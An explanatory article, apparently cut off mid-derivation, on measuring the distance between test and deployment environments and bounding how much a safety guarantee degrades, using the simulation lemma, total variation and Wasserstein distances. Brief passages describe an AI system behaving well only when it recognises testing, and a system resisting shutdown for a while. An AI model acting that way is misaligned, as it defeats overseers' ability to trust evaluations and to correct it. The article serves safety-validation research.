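# Measuring how different a test environment is from deployment, and how much of a safety guarantee survives

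## What a safety guarantee says, and why it may not carry over

An environment distance is a number that measures how much two settings differ in what happens to a system acting in them. Engineers need such a number when they have shown that a system is safe in one setting, often a simulator, and want to use it in another. They can then use a theorem to convert the distance into a limit on how much worse the system can do in the new setting. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses the rewards and costs that follow its actions to learn how to act, and on older work in probability and theoretical computer science. A *guarantee* is a limit, proved or backed by statistics, on a quantity such as expected cost or the probability of failure. Engineers establish the guarantee in the *test environment*, and people then use the system in the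 *deployment environment*.

The two settings differ for practical reasons. Corso, Moss and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification, and that testing them in the real world during development can be too dangerous. So developers test them in simulators, and increasingly train them there too. Tangri and Calliess (2026) explain in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that training in simulation lets a learner try unsafe behaviour without hurting anyone, and that simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to gather. But a controller that keeps to its safety limit in the simulator may break it in production. They write that the decision to deploy currently rests on "unquantified judgment" or on trials of the controller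 whose safety is in doubt.

Meeting a safety limit in testing does not by itself guarantee anything about deployment, because the deployment environment could be anything. If we also know the distance between the two environments, we can put an upper bound on how much the expected cost in deployment will exceed the tested figure. It is harder to say whether that bound is ever small enough to be useful.

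### States, costs and discounting

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost for each step. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state, possibly at random. Once the policy is fixed, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

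The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For example, if a pump is more likely to break as it ages, the state has to include its age. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, do the same for AI systems with memory. They include the memory's contents in the state, which makes the policy a fixed function of the state again.

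To score a policy, add up its costs over time, with later steps counting for less:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The result is the policy's *value*, or its discounted cost when the quantities are costs. In Tangri and Calliess's setting, a policy is safe if its discounted cost in production is at most a stated limit.

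Discounting has a physical interpretation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, recall that a discount factor of $\gamma$ is equivalent to a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the process ends at each step. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore describes a mission of random length that lasts 100 steps on average. This average length, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is called the *effective horizon*. If no step costs more than 1, it is also the largest possible total discounted cost.

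Steps beyond the effective horizon still count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and later steps carry the rest. Kearns and Singh (2002) show in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that, for costs of at most 1, looking ahead $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ steps is enough to ensure that the remaining steps add no more than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1$, out of a possible total of 100, the formula gives 461 steps.

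### A machine that fails

The smallest useful example is a machine with two states, *working* and *failed*. Failure is permanent. The cost is 1 for each step in the failed state and 0 for each step in the working state. On each step, a working machine fails with probability $p$, which is 0.001 in the test environment and 0.003 in deployment. The discount factor is 0.99. There are no actions to choose between, so the policy has no effect, and the environments differ only in $p$.

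A machine that starts out failed costs $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, the maximum. For a machine that starts out working, it is easiest to count uptime and subtract. The machine is still working at step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^t$, so its expected discounted uptime is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-p)^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

Every step is either up or down, and so the discounted cost is

$$C(p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

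In testing, this gives a cost of $100 - 90.99 = 9.01$, and in deployment $100 - 77.10 = 22.90$, so the true gap is 13.89. If the operator had set a limit of 10, the machine would pass in testing, but its cost in deployment would be more than double the limit. The failure rate triples, but the cost rises only about two and a half times because a machine can fail only once. Under the mission reading, dividing by 100 gives the chance of failing before the mission ends, which is 9.0% in the test environment and 22.9% in deployment.

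The cost in deployment cannot exceed 100, so even without knowing its exact value, we know the gap cannot exceed 90.99. A bound larger than that is *vacuous* because it adds nothing to what the definitions already imply. Vacuous bounds are common in this field, so it is worth working out this maximum first.

The machine is a mild case because nothing in it searches for the simulator's errors, whereas training a policy for high simulated reward in effect does. *SPiDR* (2025) gives a small constructed example under domain randomization, the common practice of training across many simulators with varied parameters in the hope of covering the real environment. Training settles on the action $a_1$, which earns the most reward, however the designer weights the simulators. In the real environment, $a_1$ incurs a cost of $(\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon)\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$, which exceeds the limit,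 and the only safe action is the one that training rejected. The mismatch can draw the policy towards regions where the simulator underestimates cost.

Gunter and colleagues observe that no guarantee is available if the policy can distinguish testing from deployment with certainty, a concern more specific to AI systems. Such a system could behave well in the test for reasons that no longer apply in deployment, and measuring how faithfully the simulator reproduces friction or traffic would not help.

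### Kinds of guarantee

A guarantee that a system is "safe" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Four quantities matter most for carrying a guarantee from one environment to another: the expected discounted cost, the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps $H$, the probability of ever failing, and the time the system takes to reach a safe state.

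A limit on expected cost is not the same as a limit on the probability of failure, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. People often confuse the two. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, with no discounting. One policy is unsafe for exactly one step of every run. Another is unsafe for all 100 steps, but only in one run out of 100. Both have an expected cost of 1, but the first has a 100% probability of failure and the second has a 1% probability.

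The implication does hold in one direction, because the probability that at least one step is unsafe can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a limit on failure probability with a stricter but more tractable limit on expected cost. How much stricter depends on how the cost counts failures, so it helps to design the cost with the eventual guarantee in mind. Over 100 steps in the test environment, the machine spends an expected 4.89 steps in a failed state. That number is useless as an upper bound on the failure probability, since no probability can exceed 1, and the true value is 0.095. The bound is loose because a single early failure is counted again on every later step. If the cost counts only the step at which the machine breaks, the expected cost equals the failure probability.

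Here is what the different guarantees look like for the machine:

| Quantity | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost ($\gamma = 0.99$) | 9.01 | 22.90 |
| Probability of failure within 100 steps | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| Probability of failure within 1,000 steps | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| Probability of ever failing | 100% | 100% |
| Expected steps until failure | 1,000 | 333 |

The same change of environment looks serious in most rows but makes no difference in the fourth. The result in the last row would be good if the permanent state were a safe shutdown instead of a breakdown. Gunter and colleagues study that kind of guarantee, where the safe states are ones the system cannot leave, such as having been switched off. The guarantee limits either the expected number of steps before the system reaches a safe state or the probability that it fails to reach one. A system can meet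 this guarantee and still resist shutdown for a while or do harm before it reaches a safe state.

### Total variation, couplings and Wasserstein distance

To compare two environments, one first needs a way to compare two probability distributions, such as the distributions of the next state. The *total variation distance* is half the summed absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

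The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the machine is working, its next state is working or failed with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 in testing, and 0.997 and 0.003 in deployment. The total variation distance is therefore $\tfrac12(0.002 + 0.002) = 0.002$. Some papers leave out the half. Lobel and Parr state their transition error as the full sum, which here would be 0.004, so mixing the two conventions causes a factor-of-two error. Total variation also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give any single event, which is why it suits limits on failure probability.

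A *coupling* pairs the outcomes of two random processes while leaving each process, taken by itself, unchanged. We can couple the two machines by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 at each step. Both machines fail if the number is below 0.001, only the deployed machine fails if it is between 0.001 and 0.003, and neither fails if it is above 0.003. Each machine still fails at its own rate. When both are working, their next states differ with probability 0.002, which is the total variation distance and the lowest probability any coupling can achieve. Drawing a separate, independent number for each machine is also a coupling, but their next states would then differ with probability about 0.004.

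Using the shared number at every step couples the two machines' histories, so the deployed machine never outlasts the tested one. The gap of 13.89 is the expected discounted number of steps on which the deployed machine is down while the tested one is still running. A one-step difference of 0.002 grows this large because the machine faces the extra risk at every step and each extra failure is permanent.

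Total variation has one serious weakness: it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose that in the simulator a vehicle stops after 10 metres or 12 metres, with equal probability, and in reality after 10.1 or 12.1. The two distributions share no outcome, so their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the real vehicle never stopped at all. The *Wasserstein distance* fixes this. Picture each distribution as a pile of earth with total mass 1. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance one has to move the earth to turn one pile into the other:

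$$W_d(P,Q) = \min_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\left[d(X,Y)\right]$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between individual outcomes, and a coupling pairs the outcomes $X$ and $Y$. For the vehicle, the result is 0.1 metres.

The Wasserstein distance depends heavily on the choice of $d$. If "working" and "failed" are 1 apart, the machine's one-step Wasserstein distance is 0.002, the same as total variation. If they are 100 apart, because an immediate failure carries a penalty of 100, the distance is 0.2.

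### The guarantee limits the choice of distance

The vehicle example also shows why one can't just choose whichever distance measure gives the smaller number. Suppose an obstacle stands 12.05 metres away. The vehicle never hits it in the simulator but hits it half the time in reality, although the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 metres. A small Wasserstein distance limits the change in any quantity that varies gradually with the outcome, such as the average stopping distance. It doesn't limit the change in collision probability in the same way, because a stopping distance just over 12.05 metres means a collision and one just under it doesn't. Using a Wasserstein distance to bound the probability of failure therefore requires a safety margin around the failure threshold, or some other assumption about how much probability lies close to it.

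For failure within $H$ steps, total variation is therefore the natural choice. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses it for a policy trained on a simplified model, then run on the full system, where an inner control loop tracks the policy's commands. The tracking error bounds the one-step total variation mismatch, which in turn gives a lower bound on the probability that the full system stays safe up to time $T$. To achieve a particular safety level after the transfer, a designer can require a higher one in the simplified model.

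Either distance can work for an expected discounted cost. Total variation requires only an upper limit on the cost per step, while Wasserstein distance requires that costs and future behaviour change gradually from state to state.

Guarantees without a time limit are much harder to carry over. Suppose a machine cannot fail in the test environment but fails with probability one in a billion per step in deployment. The one-step total variation distance is a billionth, yet the probability of ever failing goes from 0 to 1. Guarantees about the expected time to reach a safe state have the same problem. If a system shuts down with probability 0.001 per step in testing and never in deployment, the distance is 0.001, but the expected time to shutdown goes from 1,000 steps to infinity. However small the one-step distance, these guarantees need further conditions to carry over. Gunter and colleagues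 prove that if the expected shutdown time was at most $N$ steps, near-optimal policies keep it to at most $N+1$, provided that the environments are sufficiently similar and that no state closely resembles a safe state but can be escaped.

### Where the tools come from

These ideas developed separately. Bisimulation, a relation between states that behave alike, comes from the theory of concurrent processes, where Park and Milner developed it in the 1980s. Researchers in modal logic and set theory arrived at it at roughly the same time, according to Sangiorgi's *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011). Larsen and Skou extended it to systems with chance in them, and in 2004 Ferns and colleagues turned it into a graded distance for MDPs. The simulation lemma, which limits the difference in a policy's value between two MDPs with the same states, is due to Kearns and Singh, who needed to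 know how accurate a learned model must be before a program can plan with it. The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, a problem that Monge formalised in 1781 and Kantorovich later recast in terms of probability (*Tropical Optimal Transport and Wasserstein Distances*, 2019). Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) connected two of these ideas in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, showing that the bisimulation metric is an optimal transport distance for Markov chains, which are MDPs with no actions to choose.

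### The order of work

Somebody who has to produce a bound for a real system, or check one, would do well to go in this order:

1. State the guarantee: which quantity, which limit, which policy and which starting state. For the machine, it is a discounted cost of at most 10, starting from "working".
2. Choose a distance that controls that quantity. With the same states on both sides, total variation and the simulation lemma are the place to start. If outcomes are close but never identical, try Wasserstein distance, and if the states themselves don't match, a bisimulation metric.
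3. Fix the horizon, as a discount factor or a number of steps, according to how long the system will run. Do this before seeing the bound, since a shorter horizon nearly always makes the result look better.
4. Compute the distance, or estimate it from samples and carry the sampling error along.
5. Set the margin. The tested figure plus the bound has to stay under the limit. The machine's 9.01 leaves room for 0.99, and since the true gap is 13.89, every valid bound will say no.
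6. Check for the known failures, above all for states that look safe to the chosen distance and are not.

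## When both environments have the same states: the simulation lemma

The machine is the simplest case of a common situation, in which both environments have the same states and actions and differ only in the cost of each step and the probability of each next state. The simulation lemma uses those differences to bound the gap in total cost. Kearns and Singh proved it for learned models, but it also applies to simulators, which approximate the real system in the same way.

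### What has to be known

Fix a policy. Let $c(s)$ be the expected cost of a step in state $s$ of the test environment, and $P(y \mid s)$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $y$. The same symbols with a hat belong to deployment, and all costs lie between 0 and 1. The lemma needs two numbers, each of them the largest error in any state:

$$\varepsilon_R = \max_s |\hat c(s) - c(s)|, \qquad \varepsilon_T = \max_s \sum_y |\hat P(y \mid s) - P(y \mid s)|$$

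As in Lobel and Parr, $\varepsilon_T$ is the full sum, so $\delta = \varepsilon_T/2$ is the total variation distance in the worst state. For the machine, $\varepsilon_R = 0$, because a failed step costs 1 in both environments. The worst state is "working", where $\varepsilon_T = 0.004$ and $\delta = 0.002$.

For a fixed policy, these limits have to hold only for the actions that the policy takes. If the policy might still change, they have to hold for every action in every state.

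Published bounds measure the transition error in different ways, which can matter a lot when checking one. Kearns and Singh originally limited the error in each probability, and later work limited the sum of these errors instead. With 1,000 possible next states, an error of 0.0001 in each probability can add up to 0.1.

### The classic bound, step by step

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the cost of the present step and the discounted average value of the next state:

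$$V(s) = c(s) + \gamma \sum_y P(y \mid s)\, V(y)$$

The same equation holds in deployment, with hats. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract $\gamma \sum_y \hat P(y \mid s) V(y)$. The gap splits into three terms:

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \underbrace{\hat c(s) - c(s)}_{\text{cost error}} + \underbrace{\gamma \sum_y \big[\hat P(y \mid s) - P(y \mid s)\big] V(y)}_{\text{going to the wrong state}} + \underbrace{\gamma \sum_y \hat P(y \mid s) \big[\hat V(y) - V(y)\big]}_{\text{gap from the next state on}}$$

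The cost error is at most $\varepsilon_R$.

The differences in square brackets in the middle term sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from every $V(y)$ doesn't change the term. All values lie between 0 and $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. Subtracting the midpoint of that range leaves numbers of magnitude at most $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$, so the middle term is at most $\frac{\gamma\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}$.

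The last term is an average of the same gap at later states. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap from any starting state, this term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Putting the three together gives

$$\Delta \le \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma \varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma \Delta,$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the classic simulation lemma:

$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

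The second term contains the square of the effective horizon because a transition error can occur at every step, and each error can affect all later costs. In one step, the deployed machine's probability of moving to the wrong state is higher by 0.002. Being in the wrong state can increase the total discounted cost by up to 100, the effective horizon, so after discounting by one step the error adds at most $0.99 \times 0.002 \times 100 = 0.198$. Repeating the error over 100 effective steps brings the bound to 19.8. An error in cost doesn't change which state comes next, so it is multiplied by the effective horizon only once. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost error of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, while a total variation distance of 0.01 adds 99.

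The squared horizon is a practical nuisance for people who train policies inside learned models. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it as the reason some methods run their model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

### Following the probability that the environments still share

The last term of the classic proof is loose because it adds 0.002 to the allowed drift between the two environments at every step, no matter how far apart they already are. The total reaches 1, the maximum possible, after 500 steps, and an impossible 2 after 1,000.

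Lobel and Parr fix this by following what the environments still have in common. Let $P_t(y)$ and $\hat P_t(y)$ be the probabilities of being in state $y$ at step $t$, and define the overlap as

$$m_t = \sum_y \min\big(P_t(y), \hat P_t(y)\big).$$

The overlap of two distributions is always 1 minus their total variation distance. Both environments start in the same state, so $m_0 = 1$. Now take the shared probability sitting in some state $s$ and move it forward one step. Both environments send at least a fraction $\min(P(y \mid s), \hat P(y \mid s))$ of it to each state $y$. Added up over $y$, those fractions come to 1 minus the total variation distance at $s$, which is at least $1-\delta$. So at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the shared probability survives each step, and

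$$m_t \ge (1-\delta)^t.$$

If two coupled copies of a system start in the same state, and at each step while they still match they move to different states with probability at most $\delta$, then they still match after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$.

The costs are now easy to handle. At step $t$, the shared part of the probability incurs costs that differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and the rest can differ by at most 1. The gap at that step is no more than $1 - (1-\varepsilon_R)(1-\delta)^t$. Discounting and adding up all the steps gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

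$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

Unlike the classic bound, this one can never exceed the maximum cost of $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$.

Replacing $1-(1-\delta)^t$ with $t\delta$ in the tight bound gives the classic bound. The two expressions are nearly equal while $t\delta$ is small. The classic bound is therefore the linearisation of the tight one around zero error, and Lobel and Parr point out that no other linear bound could be tighter there. The replacement loosens the bound only slightly if most of the discounted weight falls on early steps. For the machine, $t\delta$ passes 1 at step 500. Less than 1% of the weight lies beyond that step with $\gamma = 0.99$, but about 61% does with $\gamma = 0.999$.

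There is a quick way to convert one bound into the other when the costs agree. Let $x = \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$. The classic bound is a fraction $x$ of the maximum cost, and the tight bound is a fraction $\frac{x}{1+x}$. The classic bound therefore exceeds the maximum as soon as the total variation distance is larger than about $1-\gamma$. For the machine:

| | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
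|---|---|---|
| Maximum cost | 100 | 1,000 |
| Classic bound on the gap | 19.8 | 1,998 |
| Tight bound on the gap | 16.5 | 666 |
| True gap | 13.9 | 250 |
| Maximum cost minus tested cost | 91.0 | 500 |

At $\gamma = 0.999$ both bounds are vacuous. The classic bound is twice the largest cost the machine can have. The tight bound is 666, but the tested cost is already about 500, so the cost in deployment can't be more than 500 higher even without the bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$ both bounds are informative, but for a bound to fit within the operator's margin of 0.99, the two failure rates would have to agree to within about 0.0001 per step.

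### Why nobody can tighten it further

Lobel and Parr show that their bound is the best possible with two environments that attain it. Both have two states, and the second state always gives a reward of 0. In one environment, the first state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the system never leaves the state it starts in. In the other, the first state gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon_R$ per step, and the system moves from the first state to the second with probability $\varepsilon_T/2$ on each step and never returns. Starting from the first state, the two values differ by exactly the bound.

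With uptime as the reward and $\varepsilon_R = 0$, this is the same machine as before, except that it never fails in testing and fails with probability 0.002 per step in deployment. Its expected downtime in deployment is $100 - 83.5 = 16.5$ steps. The mismatch acts like extra discounting. At each step, the mission has a 1% chance of ending and the machine has a further 0.2% chance of leaving the good state, so the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to 83.5.

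The real machine has a smaller gap, 13.9, because it sometimes fails in testing too, and once it has failed, a further failure makes no difference. Other systems can fall below the bound because a controller with good feedback may bring two diverged trajectories back to the same state, while the proof treats probability as permanently lost once the environments diverge.

So no cleverer proof can extract a smaller number from $\varepsilon_R$, $\varepsilon_T$ and $\gamma$ alone. A smaller bound needs more information about the system.

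### Failure within a fixed number of steps

For a limit on the probability of failure within $H$ steps, the overlap argument is even shorter, since costs don't enter into it. After $H$ steps, the two distributions over states share at least $(1-\delta)^H$. Total variation limits the difference in probability of any event. If failure is permanent, "the system has failed by step $H$" is an event about the state at step $H$, and so

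$$\big|\hat p_H - p_H\big| \le 1 - (1-\delta)^H,$$

where $p_H$ and $\hat p_H$ are the failure probabilities in testing and deployment. If a system can recover from failure, the designer can add a flag to the state that records whether it has ever failed. The flag makes no difference to $\delta$, provided that both environments count the same states as failures.

For the machine over 100 steps, the bound is 0.181. Adding it to the tested 9.5% gives a ceiling of 27.7%, close to the true figure of 26.0%. Over 1,000 steps, adding up the one-step distances gives a bound of 2, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The overlap bound is 0.865, against a true gap of 0.318. This doesn't help either, because the tested failure probability is 63.2% and the deployed one can't be more than 36.8 percentage points higher. Both bounds are uninformative because 1,000 steps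 is too long compared with $1/\delta$, which is 500 steps.

Lobel and Parr also give a version for total cost over $H$ steps without discounting:

$$\Delta_H \le H - (1-\varepsilon_R)\,\frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}$$

The corresponding classic bound is $\varepsilon_R H + \varepsilon_T H(H-1)/4$. Over 1,000 steps, the classic bound limits the machine's extra downtime to 999 steps and the tight bound limits it to 568, while the true figure is roughly 315. The tested machine is up for an expected 632 of those steps, so the tight bound guarantees an expected uptime of at least 64 steps in deployment.

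### Policies optimised in the simulator

Papers often state the lemma with an extra factor of two because they bound a different quantity. Suppose an engineer trains the best possible policy for the simulator and wants to know how much worse it performs in deployment than the best policy *for deployment*. Let $B$ be the simulation lemma's bound, which holds for every policy. The trained policy performs at most $B$ worse in deployment than in the simulator. In the simulator, it performs at least as well as the best policy for deployment, which performs at most $B$ worse there than in deployment. The trained policy is therefore at most $2B$ worse in deployment than the best policy for deployment.

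Both halves can happen at once. Suppose $B = 16.5$, and plan A costs 20 in the simulator while plan B costs 21, so the engineer picks A. In deployment, A might cost 36.5 and B only 4.5, which would make A the worse choice by 32.

To check whether a chosen policy stays under a safety limit, an engineer usually needs to add $B$ only once, because any policy's deployed cost is at most its simulated cost plus $B$, however the policy was found. This works only if $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_T$ cover every action that training could have settled on, so errors measured under an earlier policy aren't enough.

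### Averaging over the states the policy visits

The worst state in a large system may be one that the policy almost never enters. Luo and colleagues add that the maximum error over all states and actions is hard to assess in practice, because the data come only from states and actions that some policy visited. These two problems motivate a version of the lemma that replaces the maximum with an average.

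Before anyone takes a maximum, the lemma is an exact equation. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, writes it in matrix form. With equal costs in both environments, it amounts to unrolling the three-term equation above over time:

$$\hat V(s_0) - V(s_0) = \gamma \sum_s \hat d(s) \sum_y \big[\hat P(y \mid s) - P(y \mid s)\big] V(y)$$

Here $\hat d(s)$, the policy's *occupancy*, is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ in deployment. For the machine, only "working" contributes, with an occupancy of 77.10. On each visit, an extra 0.002 of probability goes to a state that is worse by $100 - 9.01 = 90.99$. Multiplying $0.99 \times 77.10 \times 0.002 \times 90.99$ gives 13.89, the true gap.

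Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, replace only the difference in value with its maximum and keep the visits:

$$|\hat V(s_0) - V(s_0)| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \sum_s \hat d(s)\, \mathrm{TV}(s)$$

This gives 15.3 for the machine, which is lower than the tight bound of 16.5 because it uses extra information, the occupancy. The gain can be far larger in a system with many states. For example, a delivery robot's simulator might be exact everywhere except on ice, where its predictions are completely wrong, with a total variation distance of 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the worst-state bound is 99 out of 100. If the robot's expected discounted number of steps on ice is 0.01, the averaged bound is 0.99. If that number is 1, the averaged bound is 99 again, since one bad step can in principle ruin everything that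 follows.

The occupancy $\hat d$ describes which states the policy visits in deployment, but the engineer wants the bound before deploying anything. Tangri and Calliess swap the roles of the two environments, so their bound averages over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. If the starting distributions differ by a total variation distance $\varepsilon_0$, the bound grows by $\varepsilon_0/(1-\gamma)$. For the machine, the simulator's occupancy of "working" is 90.99 and the bound is 18.0. This is looser than before, but the engineer can compute it without deploying a machine if the transition error is known. That error is hard to find because the simulator can supply the list of states to check, but only data from the real system can show how wrong the simulator is in each of them. In Tangri and Calliess's method, the bound affects only how much production data a test is likely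 to need, and the safety guarantee comes from the production data themselves.

If the data come from a different policy, the average is over the wrong states. Dann and colleagues express this with a coverage constant $\kappa$, defined so that the occupancy of every policy under consideration is everywhere at most $\kappa$ times the share of the data collected there. The bound becomes $\frac{\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}$ times the average total variation distance in the data. One of the two factors of the effective horizon is now inside $\kappa$, which is at least $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ because a policy's discounted visits add up to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ while the shares of the data add up to 1. If a policy visits somewhere that the data never reach, no finite $\kappa$ exists and there is no guarantee.

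Luo and colleagues give another version, with a penalty for straying from the policy that collected the data. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If the divergence is at most $\varepsilon_\pi$ in every state, the penalty is $\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$ for costs of at most 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty alone reaches the maximum cost of 100 when $\varepsilon_\pi$ is 0.0000125. Tangri and Calliess note in a different context that a divergence of 0.00005, four times as large, is still far too small to allow any useful change of policy. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but at this horizon it is unlikely to certify a new policy.

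### Simulators learned for particular policies

Since the lemma cannot be improved using the same information, Dann and colleagues try to improve the simulator instead. Developers usually train one to predict the next state well on average, which still leaves errors for a policy to exploit. Dann and colleagues propose choosing the simulator that minimises the largest gap in value over a whole set of policies:

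$$\min_{\text{simulator}}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big| V_\pi(\text{real}) - V_\pi(\text{simulator}) \big|$$

They also object to the usual training loss, which in effect minimises KL divergence. Converting KL divergence to total variation distance requires Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and the square root can make the resulting bound loose. For the machine, the KL divergence of the real transition from the simulated one is 0.0013. The inequality gives an upper bound of 0.025 on the distance, about 13 times the true 0.002, and any bound built on it at $\gamma = 0.99$ is useless.

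There are far too many policies to solve the inner maximisation by trying each one, but the visited-states lemma makes the problem manageable. It shows that the gap for any policy is at most a constant times the sum of the simulator's one-step errors along the policy's path through the real environment. That sum has the same form as a total reward, so Dann and colleagues define an "Error-MDP", which has the real environment's states, actions and transitions, but whose reward at each step is the simulator's error. They measure the error by Wasserstein distance, so the constant depends on how steeply the value changes from state to state. Finding the policy that accumulates the most error is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Their algorithm alternates between estimating where the simulator is wrong, sending a policy there to collect real data, and retraining the simulator.

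In their first set of benchmarks, they tested prediction on five control tasks, with training data that under-represented difficult events such as ground contact. Their method reduced the error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with a conventionally trained simulator. The method is meant to trade average accuracy for accuracy in these regions, and on the pendulum task the error there fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison somewhat favors their method because the conventional simulator had only the biased initial data, so some of the gain must come from collecting better data.

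In a second, fairer experiment, each method collected a million steps of its own data, and then a new policy trained entirely inside each finished simulator. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best achievable real performance on all four tasks, while those trained in the conventional simulators failed on three.

The theorem behind the algorithm holds in only one direction. If no policy can accumulate much error, then no policy has a large gap, but a policy can accumulate a lot of error that has no effect on value. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television playing static in the background, which a good simulator can ignore. An error-seeking policy could spend its time watching that television, unless the distance between states excludes the screen.

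For safety work, the data collection is the larger obstacle. The method requires active sampling in the real environment, and it deliberately samples where the simulator is wrong. In these experiments the "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, so a crash did no harm. On a physical system, operators would first need reason to believe that the error-seeking policy is safe to run.

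## When outcomes are close but never identical: Wasserstein bounds

The overlap argument behind the simulation lemma counts only probability that lands in exactly the same state in both environments. That suits a machine that either works or doesn't, but fails for most physical systems. If a simulated robot arm moves its gripper to 50 cm and the real arm moves it to 51 cm, with no randomness in either, the total variation distance is 1, as it was for the vehicle's stopping distances. If every state has an error like this, the lemma at $\gamma = 0.99$ allows a gap of 99 out of a possible 100, because only the cost of the starting state is certain to agree.

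Outcomes can often be close but never identical even when the environment is random. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) considers an environment that moves the state up or down by $c_1$ with equal probability, and a model that uses $c_2$ instead. Unless the two constants are equal, the KL divergence is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is $|c_1 - c_2|$. The same problem arises with models built from data. If the real disturbances vary continuously and the model draws them from a list of recorded ones, the total variation distance stays at 1 however long the list gets. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, give this as a main reason for using Wasserstein distance, which shrinks as data accumulate under mild conditions.

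### From a distance between outcomes to a gap in value

A small Wasserstein distance is only useful if nearby states have similar values. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function $f$ makes this precise. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\, d(x,y)$$

for every pair of states, where $d$ is the distance between states. In other words, it is the steepest slope of the function. A function is *Lipschitz* if this number is finite.

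Now take any coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$, with paired outcomes $X$ and $Y$. The averages of $f$ differ by at most the average of $|f(X) - f(Y)|$, which is at most $L$ times the average distance between $X$ and $Y$. The best coupling makes that average distance equal to the Wasserstein distance, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f\big| \le L\, W_d(P,Q).$$

Kantorovich duality shows that the bound can't be tightened in general, because for some function with Lipschitz constant 1, the difference between its averages under the two distributions equals the Wasserstein distance. Proving the bound requires only the easier direction of duality, which holds for every coupling, so an engineer who can't find the best coupling can use a worse one and still get a valid, larger number. *IDEA* (2026), a method for moving multi-agent controllers out of simulation, relies on this in its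 proof. The same action is applied in both environments, and the average discrepancy between the resulting states is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. This discrepancy measures a one-step error only if both runs begin each step from the same state.

The rest of the proof follows the classic simulation lemma. The gap in value had three terms, and the middle one, for going to the wrong state, was $\gamma \sum_y [\hat P(y \mid s) - P(y \mid s)]\,V(y)$. If $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the value function $V$, and $\varepsilon_W$ is the largest one-step Wasserstein distance in any state, this term is at most $\gamma L_V \varepsilon_W$. Solving for the largest gap $\Delta$ as before gives

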